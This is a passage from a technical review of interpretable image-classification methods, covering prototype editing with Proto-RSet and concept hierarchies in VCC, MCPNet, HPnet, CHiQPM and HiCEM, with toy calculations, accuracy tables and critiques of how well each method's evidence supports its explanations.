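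*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* argues that its explanations cannot mislead. They do guarantee the predicted class, since no image that fits the listed scores gets a different one. But those scores measure similarity in latent space. For the networks trained on compressed images, the method could prove that a high "head" score guarantees the prediction without showing the user that the score depended on compression.

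### Removing bad prototypes

One practical response is to let users delete bad prototypes. Proto-RSet, which Donnelly and colleagues used to find alternative last layers for a trained ProtoPNet, was designed for this purpose. Setting a prototype's weight to zero can harm accuracy, because the other weights were fitted with that prototype present. Retraining takes time and may not solve the problem.

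Proto-RSet changes only the last layer. Close to the best weights w*, the training loss rises roughly like a bowl, so the acceptable weights w satisfy

(w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ 2(θ − ℓ*)

where ℓ* is the lowest loss, θ is the highest loss the user accepts, and the matrix H records how steeply the loss rises in each direction. These weights form an ellipsoid. Deleting prototype j means finding a point in the ellipsoid where w_j = 0.

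Suppose a toy model has two prototypes and the loss 1 + (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + 0.1(w₁ − w₂)². The best weights are 1 and 1, with a loss of 1. If the user deletes the first prototype and w₂ stays at 1, the loss rises to 2.1. If w₂ moves to 1.82, the loss is only 1.36, which is within a limit of 1.5. With a limit of 1.3, no value of w₂ would work, and Proto-RSet would report that the model needs the first prototype. Users can also require a minimum weight for a prototype they trust, or add randomly chosen training patches as candidate prototypes when too few good models remain.

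Donnelly and colleagues tested this on images of birds, cars and dogs, using six backbones. Describing the set of good models took less than 20 minutes for each trained network, and later edits took seconds. They removed up to 100 random prototypes one after another, and accuracy held steady. Of the other methods they tried, only deleting the prototypes and refitting all remaining weights did as well. They also had users remove an artificial bias from a bird classifier and simplified a classifier for skin cancer.

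Deleting a prototype leaves the kernels unchanged, so another prototype may still respond to the same background or compression traces. The user also has to recognise which prototypes are bad, and Elhadri and colleagues note that ambiguous prototypes make this difficult for any method that relies on human inspection. A user who deleted the prototype with the red webbed feet, believing that webbing was irrelevant to the species, would have removed a detector of red.

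## Whether a concept hierarchy explains the prediction

An explanatory graph links patterns that occur together, so it cannot show that a horse's ears made the network answer "horse".

Suppose a toy network scores "bird" as 2 × wing + 0 × foot, and every bird in its training photographs has visible wings and feet. A graph of which concepts occur together will connect feet to birds as strongly as it connects wings. Erasing each part in turn would show that only the wings affect the score. A description of a network can therefore explain its predictions, but someone has to test it by changing the image or the network. Alternatively, the explanation can be built in by making the network compute its prediction from the hierarchy.

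Researchers use the word "hierarchy" for several things. It can mean the layers of a network, in which edges combine into wheels and wheels into trucks. It can mean a taxonomy of classes, in which a capuchin is a primate and a primate is an animal. It can also mean concepts divided into sub-concepts, such as vegetables into onions and carrots. Evidence for one kind is not evidence for another. For example, a network may group capuchins with other primates without recognizing them by combining smaller parts.

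### Concepts in successive layers

In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) find concepts in several layers of a trained network and measure the links between them. They criticise an earlier kind of graph for covering only object parts in single kernels and for having no meaningful edge weights. Their description of that graph fits the explanatory graph.

The method starts with 50 photographs of one class, such as tow trucks. In the highest chosen layer, it groups positions with similar latent patches, which divides each photograph into regions. It then subdivides these regions in the next layer down, and so on. For each region, it blanks out the rest of the photograph, runs the result through the network again and averages each channel over all positions. K-means clustering sorts the resulting vectors into 25 groups per layer, and the method discards the small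 groups. The centre of each remaining group is a concept. Because this centre is a vector across all channels, a single kernel does not have to stand for one concept.

To link an earlier concept ("wheel") to a later one ("wheel on a road"), the method trains a linear classifier to separate wheel regions from random images in the earlier layer. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary points towards "wheel". For every region of the later concept, the method then calculates whether a small step in this direction would bring the later layer's features closer to the centre of "wheel on a road". The weight of the link is

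weight = (regions for which the step reduces the distance) / (all regions of the later concept)

If the step helps for 40 of 50 regions, the weight is 0.8. A direction with no systematic effect would have a weight of about 0.5, and Kowal and colleagues keep only links whose weights differ significantly from that.

The weight measures how often the earlier concept helps, so a link can have a weight of 1 even if "wheel" barely changes the later layer. A weight of 0.1 means that the step leads away from the later concept in nine out of ten regions, so the earlier concept counts against it. But the diagrams draw larger weights as darker lines, which makes such a link look only weak.

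In the networks examined, the number of concepts per class peaked at around 20 about a third of the way through the network and fell to about two in the last layer, usually the object and its background. The graphs can also help trace mistakes. When a ResNet-50 classified a tricycle as a rickshaw, the tricycle's collapsible hood matched rickshaw concepts from the second of four layers onwards.

#### Testing the concepts and the links

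To test the concepts, Kowal and colleagues picked one at random in each of four layers for 50 ImageNet classes and subtracted its direction from the features. As they subtracted more, accuracy on the class fell faster than it did with random directions, so the concepts matter to the output. But a random direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to most of what the network uses, so a concept's direction can easily have a larger effect.

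The links were tested by averaging the weights along all paths from a concept to the class and comparing this average with the summed class scores of the concept's regions. The two were positively correlated, but this is weaker evidence because the sum tends to grow with the number of regions, so a concept can score highly just by being common. A direct test of a link would suppress "wheel" in the earlier layer and check whether "wheel on a road" weakens more than unrelated concepts do.

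The graph makes no predictions, so it has no accuracy of its own. Building it for one class takes about 15 minutes with four layers and about 36 hours with all layers.

#### Classifying from several layers at once

MCPNet uses concepts from several layers to calculate its prediction. In *MCPNet*, Wang, Wang and Chiu (2024) argue that ProtoPNet and its successors explain only the last layer. They divide the channels in each of four layers into groups. With 32 channels per group, a ResNet-50 has 120 groups. A training penalty discourages groups in the same layer from carrying the same information.

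Each group has one prototype, which is the main direction of its values over all positions in all training images. The method finds it with a version of principal component analysis that gives strong activations more weight. The group's response to a new image is the highest cosine similarity to the prototype at any position, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

There is no final linear layer. The network compares an image's responses with the average responses of each class and chooses the class with the smallest Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

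JS(D, C) = ½ Σ D log(D/M) + ½ Σ C log(C/M), where M = (D + C)/2

Suppose there are only two concepts and an image's response is split 80% to 20% between them. The image's divergence is 0.007 from a class whose average split is 70% to 30%, and 0.13 from a class whose average split is 30% to 70%. An image that lacks a concept typical of a class is also further from that class's average.

The table compares accuracy on full photographs, in percent, with that of ordinary networks.

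| Backbone | Birds, MCPNet | Birds, ordinary | 50 kinds of animal, MCPNet | 50 kinds of animal, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.2 | 77.9 | 93.9 | 94.9 |
| Inception v3 | 78.9 | 79.4 | 94.6 | 95.5 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 83.5 | 84.6 | 95.6 | 96.6 |

The concepts also carry over to new classes. Given five photographs of each animal missing from its training data, MCPNet correctly classified 73.8% of further photographs. The features of an ordinary network, used in the same way, reached 60.6%. Comparisons with other prototype networks are less informative because some failed to train. On a tenth of ImageNet, for example, PIP-Net reached 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes.

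MCPNet has concepts at several levels but doesn't link them. Its explanation is a single list that includes a colour from an early layer and a face from a late one, without showing whether the face depends on the colour. The accuracy figures also don't show how much the early layers contribute.

A later version, *MCPNet++* (Wang, Wang and Chiu, 2026), addresses this second problem by randomly leaving out the concepts of one layer at a time during training, so that the classifier cannot rely on the most informative layer alone. It also extends the method to transformers and uses a language model to suggest several descriptions for each concept. In one example, the network classified a wolf as a fox. After an edit turned the fur grey, the network classified the image correctly, and the concept responses changed too. This is the right kind of test, but one edited photograph is not enough to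 establish how often the concepts explain the network's errors.

### Taxonomies of classes

ProtoPNet can show why it classified an image as a clay-colored sparrow, but not what makes the pictured animal a bird. Hase, Chen and colleagues (2019), three of whom helped design ProtoPNet, introduce HPnet in *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes*. HPnet uses a taxonomy, with a separate set of prototypes for each branching point. The prototypes at the top separate broad groups such as animals and vehicles, those under "animal" separate primates from other animals, and those under "primate" separate capuchins from gibbons and orangutans.

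The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path:

P(capuchin) = P(animal) × P(primate, given animal) × P(capuchin, given primate)

With invented values of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.8, their product is 0.71. The network's confidence is then much higher for "primate" than for any particular primate, and a user can stop at the level that is reliable enough.

The taxonomy changes what a prototype has to represent, so a prototype's meaning depends on its place in the tree. One vehicle prototype responds to the wheels of both pickups and sports cars, which ProtoPNet's separation cost would discourage. A prototype for "ambulance" only has to distinguish ambulances from other vehicles. One such prototype seems to respond to lettering and also matches rifles and wine bottles. These extra matches may do no harm, because the network should already have classified those images as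 weapons or everyday objects.

On 15 ImageNet classes, HPnet averaged 82.6% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for ordinary VGG-16 networks and 81.6% for a version without the hierarchy. But the single VGG-16 that HPnet started from had reached 84.9%, so adding the prototypes lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

Hase and colleagues also tested classes that were not in the training data. HPnet put 62.2% of these images into the right broad group, compared with about 17% for random guessing. It classified one forklift as a vehicle mainly because of a wheel, and the four strongest prototypes supplied 74% of the vehicle score. It misclassified one revolver as an everyday object, and the tree shows at which level the mistake happened. But VGG-16 did about as well (62.3%), so the hierarchy made the predictions easier to follow but not more accurate.

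HPnet uses a taxonomy supplied by people, and it compares every set of prototypes with the same final feature map. The tree accurately describes how the network combines its probabilities, but it doesn't show how earlier layers build a representation of "capuchin", or that the network would have grouped the classes this way by itself.

*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with two levels of classes, each with its own list of named concepts proposed by GPT-4. The model predicts "dog" from general concepts and "border collie" from specific ones. A penalty discourages contradictory answers such as "cat" and "golden retriever", but the breed classifier uses only the specific concepts, so the explanation for "dog" is not a step in the calculation of "border collie".

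#### Widening the answer level by level

*CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) builds a new hierarchy for each image. It extends QPM, which scores each species by adding up five features from a shared set of 50. CHiQPM also requires the most similar pairs of species to share all but one feature. In a version with three features per species, the bronzed cowbird and the shiny cowbird differ only in a feature for a red eye.

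For a new photograph, the method lists each species' features from most to least active. If a species' activations are 5 for a dark neck, 3 for a dark wing, 1 for a long tail, 0.2 for a red eye and 0 for a pale bill, its list follows that order. The method then looks for species whose lists begin the same way as the top prediction's list.

| Species (invented features) | Its features, strongest first | Score | Leading features shared with the top prediction |
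|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | Neck, wing, red eye | 8.2 | 3 |
| Species B | Neck, wing, pale bill | 8.0 | 2 |
| Species C | Neck, tail, pale bill | 6.0 | 1 |

The answer is species A alone at the most specific level, A or B one level up, and A, B or C at the broadest level. In a real photograph of a bronzed cowbird whose red eye was hardly visible, CHiQPM found clear evidence for a group of black birds but not for any single species in it, so it returned the group, which included the right species.

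Conformal prediction, which MonoQPM also uses, determines how far to widen the answer to reach the chosen coverage (how often the answer contains the right class). The table gives the average number of classes in the answers from CHiQPM, adaptive prediction sets, and a threshold method, which keeps every class whose score passes a fixed cutoff.

| Images | Coverage (%) | CHiQPM | Threshold method | Adaptive sets |
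|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 90 | 1.73 | 1.32 | 7.20 |
| Birds | 95 | 9.05 | 2.41 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | 80 | 1.42 | 1.16 | 18.9 |
| ImageNet | 85 | 4.58 | 1.87 | 26.8 |

Norrenbrock and colleagues call these sizes competitive, which is fair at the lower coverages. At 95% coverage on birds, CHiQPM needs almost four times as many species as the threshold method, but the species in its answers are more alike by the attributes people marked in CUB-200-2011. With a ResNet-50, CHiQPM's single best answer was right for 85.3% of birds and 75.3% of ImageNet images, compared with 86.6% and 76.1% for the ordinary network.

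The hierarchy determines the set of species but not the single best answer, which comes from adding five numbers. Because the order of addition does not change the sum, the tree's route from the clearest feature to the faintest is a way of presenting the score, not a sequence of steps in the network.

When a model represents species as nearly identical, ordinary training also pushes harder on the one feature that separates them. In a toy calculation by Norrenbrock and colleagues, it pushed that feature about 4,000 times as hard as the shared ones. The "red eye" feature could then start to respond to anything typical of the bronzed cowbird. Norrenbrock and colleagues add a term to the objective that encourages all of a species' features to be active and all others inactive. This reduced the share of active features from 39.9% to 22.3% without lowering accuracy, and improved the features' match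 with marked attributes.

### Concepts divided into sub-concepts

A concept embedding model replaces the single number that a concept bottleneck model gives each concept with two vectors, c⁺ for when it is present and c⁻ for when it is absent, and mixes them according to the concept's probability p:

c = p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻

A linear layer then predicts the class from the mixed vectors of all concepts. *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) uses vectors of 16 numbers, which can encode much more than whether a concept is present.

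One of their tasks shows how much of this extra information the network uses. Each image contains two handwritten digits from 0 to 6, and the class is their sum. The only labelled concepts are whether the first digit is greater than three and whether the second is. If all digits are equally common, someone who knew only these two facts could guess the sum correctly about 27% of the time. A concept bottleneck model reached 23% accuracy, but a concept embedding model reached 92%. Most of the embedding model's success must therefore come from information in its vectors beyond the two labelled concepts, so an explanation such as "the first digit is greater than three" would be true but very incomplete.

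#### Finding sub-concepts in the vectors

Concept Splitting looks for these details. For a concept such as "first digit greater than three", it collects the vectors c for all training images and divides them into two sets by whether the network predicts that the concept is present. It then trains a sparse autoencoder on each set. Each autoencoder unit is a candidate sub-concept, and images that activate the unit receive the new label.

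Positive sub-concepts, such as "4", "5" and "6" here, occur only when the parent concept is present. Negative sub-concepts, such as "0" or "2", occur only when it is absent. The search does not require labels for the individual digits. In the digit task, one unit marked images in which the top digit is 6.

Hill and colleagues then train a new network, HiCEM, on the old and new labels together. It gives every sub-concept its own vector and probability. The vector c⁺ of the parent is the sum of its positive sub-concepts' vectors, each multiplied by its probability, and c⁻ combines the negative ones in the same way. The probability of the parent is

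p = ½ · (highest positive probability + 1 − highest negative probability)

If "6" has a probability of 0.9 and the most likely low digit has 0.2, the parent's probability is 0.85. So the sub-concepts determine the parent, and the class prediction depends on both.

#### Matching the sub-concepts with known ones

Hill and colleagues tested the sub-concepts against known concepts that they had withheld from the first network. For birds, the network learned only whether each part was light or dark, and the withheld concepts were the actual colours. They assigned each withheld concept to the candidate sub-concept that matched it best, provided the match had an AUC of at least 0.7. AUC is the probability that an image with the concept scores higher than one without it.

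The table also includes a control, a HiCEM trained without sub-concept labels. The other columns give class accuracy in percent. "Flat" means an ordinary concept embedding model given the same sub-concepts without a hierarchy.

| Images | Sub-concept AUC, control | Sub-concept AUC, HiCEM | Accuracy, no concepts | Accuracy, original concepts | Accuracy, flat | Accuracy, HiCEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
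| Two digits | 0.86 | 0.93 | 94 | 92 | 93 | 92 |
| Shapes | 0.88 | 0.93 | 89 | 89 | 87 | 87 |
| Birds | 0.81 | 0.85 | 80 | 76 | 79 | 74 |
| 50 kinds of animal | 0.73 | 0.88 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Rendered kitchens | 0.75 | 0.88 | 67 | 66 | 66 | 65 |

The labels from Concept Splitting clearly help. The hierarchy itself does not make sub-concept predictions more accurate, since the flat model had the same AUC as HiCEM on all five datasets. On birds, the flat model's class accuracy was five points higher than HiCEM's.

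The matching procedure makes the method look more reliable than it would be on new data. Each autoencoder has 12,288 units, and Hill and colleagues discarded every candidate without a match before training HiCEM. The results therefore show that the vectors contain concepts people already expected, but not how many of the remaining units are meaningful. A user without a list of expected concepts would have to sort through them by hand.

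#### The user study

ImageNet has no suitable list of sub-concepts, so Hill and colleagues asked 20 people. The researchers started with 55 broad concepts, such as "plant" and "vehicle", and used CLIP to name each sub-concept with an English word.

Participants judged the sub-concept's name to be an example of the parent concept, or the same thing, in 67.9% of cases, compared with 4.0% for randomly chosen words. When they saw an image with a sub-concept's label, 54.8% of their answers were that it showed the named thing and 38.7% were that it did not. For random images, 0.9% of answers were yes.

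Random words and images are weak controls, since a random word rarely describes a random picture. The 38.7% is more informative, but the study does not show whether each of these errors came from a badly chosen name or from a sub-concept without a clear meaning. The participants also judged names and images, not whether the network relied on the sub-concepts.

#### Correcting the network

The intervention experiments come closer to answering that question. If a person says that a sub-concept is absent, HiCEM sets its probability to 0. If the person says it is present, HiCEM sets its probability to 1 and its siblings' probabilities to 0, marks the parent as present and recalculates the class.

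Correcting sub-concepts usually raised accuracy, although some corrections had no effect or lowered it very slightly. In the control network, corrections could worsen predictions. On the bird and kitchen datasets, corrections helped HiCEM more than the flat model, which is the clearest benefit of the hierarchy itself.

Setting all siblings to 0 works for digits, because a digit cannot be both 4 and 6. It works less well for kitchens, because a kitchen can contain both onions and carrots, and confirming onions would set carrots to 0.

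The experiments show that sub-concepts affect the predicted class, but not that they account for everything in their vectors. After a correction, a sub-concept's vector still comes from the image and may contain details that the sub-concept doesn't name. A stricter test would replace each vector with its average over all images with the same label, so only the label could influence the prediction.

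#### A third level

*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) extends the method to three levels of concepts, such as fruit, apple and red apple. Each sub-concept in its autoencoder has its own smaller set of units, which can be active only when the sub-concept is. On a new dataset of rendered kitchen images, the AUC was 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for varieties of ingredients. Class accuracy was 58%, compared with 57% for HiCEM and 63% for a network without concepts. The other datasets have no labels for the third level, so the only evidence for it comes from synthetic images.

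The levels of the hierarchy are also less closely linked in the deeper network, which estimates a parent concept's probability directly from the parent's preliminary vectors, not from its sub-concepts. It can therefore give "fruit" a high probability while giving every kind of fruit a low one.

### Describing a network and computing its answer

The table compares these methods with the explanatory graph.

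| Method | What a node is | Who supplies the concepts | Does the prediction pass through the hierarchy? | Can a concept's absence count? | Evidence that the nodes affect the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory graph | A part pattern in one kernel | The method finds them, people name them | No | No | None for the class score |
| Visual Concept Connectome | A direction across a layer's channels | The method finds them, people name them | No | No, though a concept's presence can count against another | Suppressed concepts, and a correlation for the links |
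| MCPNet | The main direction of a group of channels | Training finds them, people name them | Yes, but the levels are not linked | Yes | Part of the calculation, plus an edited image in MCPNet++ |
| HPnet | A latent patch from a training image | People supply the taxonomy, training finds the patches | Yes | Barely | Part of the calculation |
| CHiQPM | A channel shared by several classes | Training finds them, people name them | Only for sets of classes | No | Part of the calculation |
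| HiCEM | A vector for a concept or sub-concept | People label broad concepts, autoencoders propose the rest | Yes | Yes | Corrections by a person |

Kowal and colleagues' suppression test would also work for the explanatory graph. Nodes with a large effect on the class score would belong in an explanation of the prediction, and the rest would only describe what the network can detect.

HiCEM also partly addresses Townsend and colleagues' objection that an explanatory graph cannot express a missing part. ERIC's condition "not grass" holds whenever a kernel is inactive, including when the kernel fails to respond to grass that is present. A negative sub-concept requires the network to detect something else, such as a 2 where a digit above three would have to be. This is a more informative reason, but it works only when something specific and visible takes the place of what is missing, which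 may not be the case for a street without grass.
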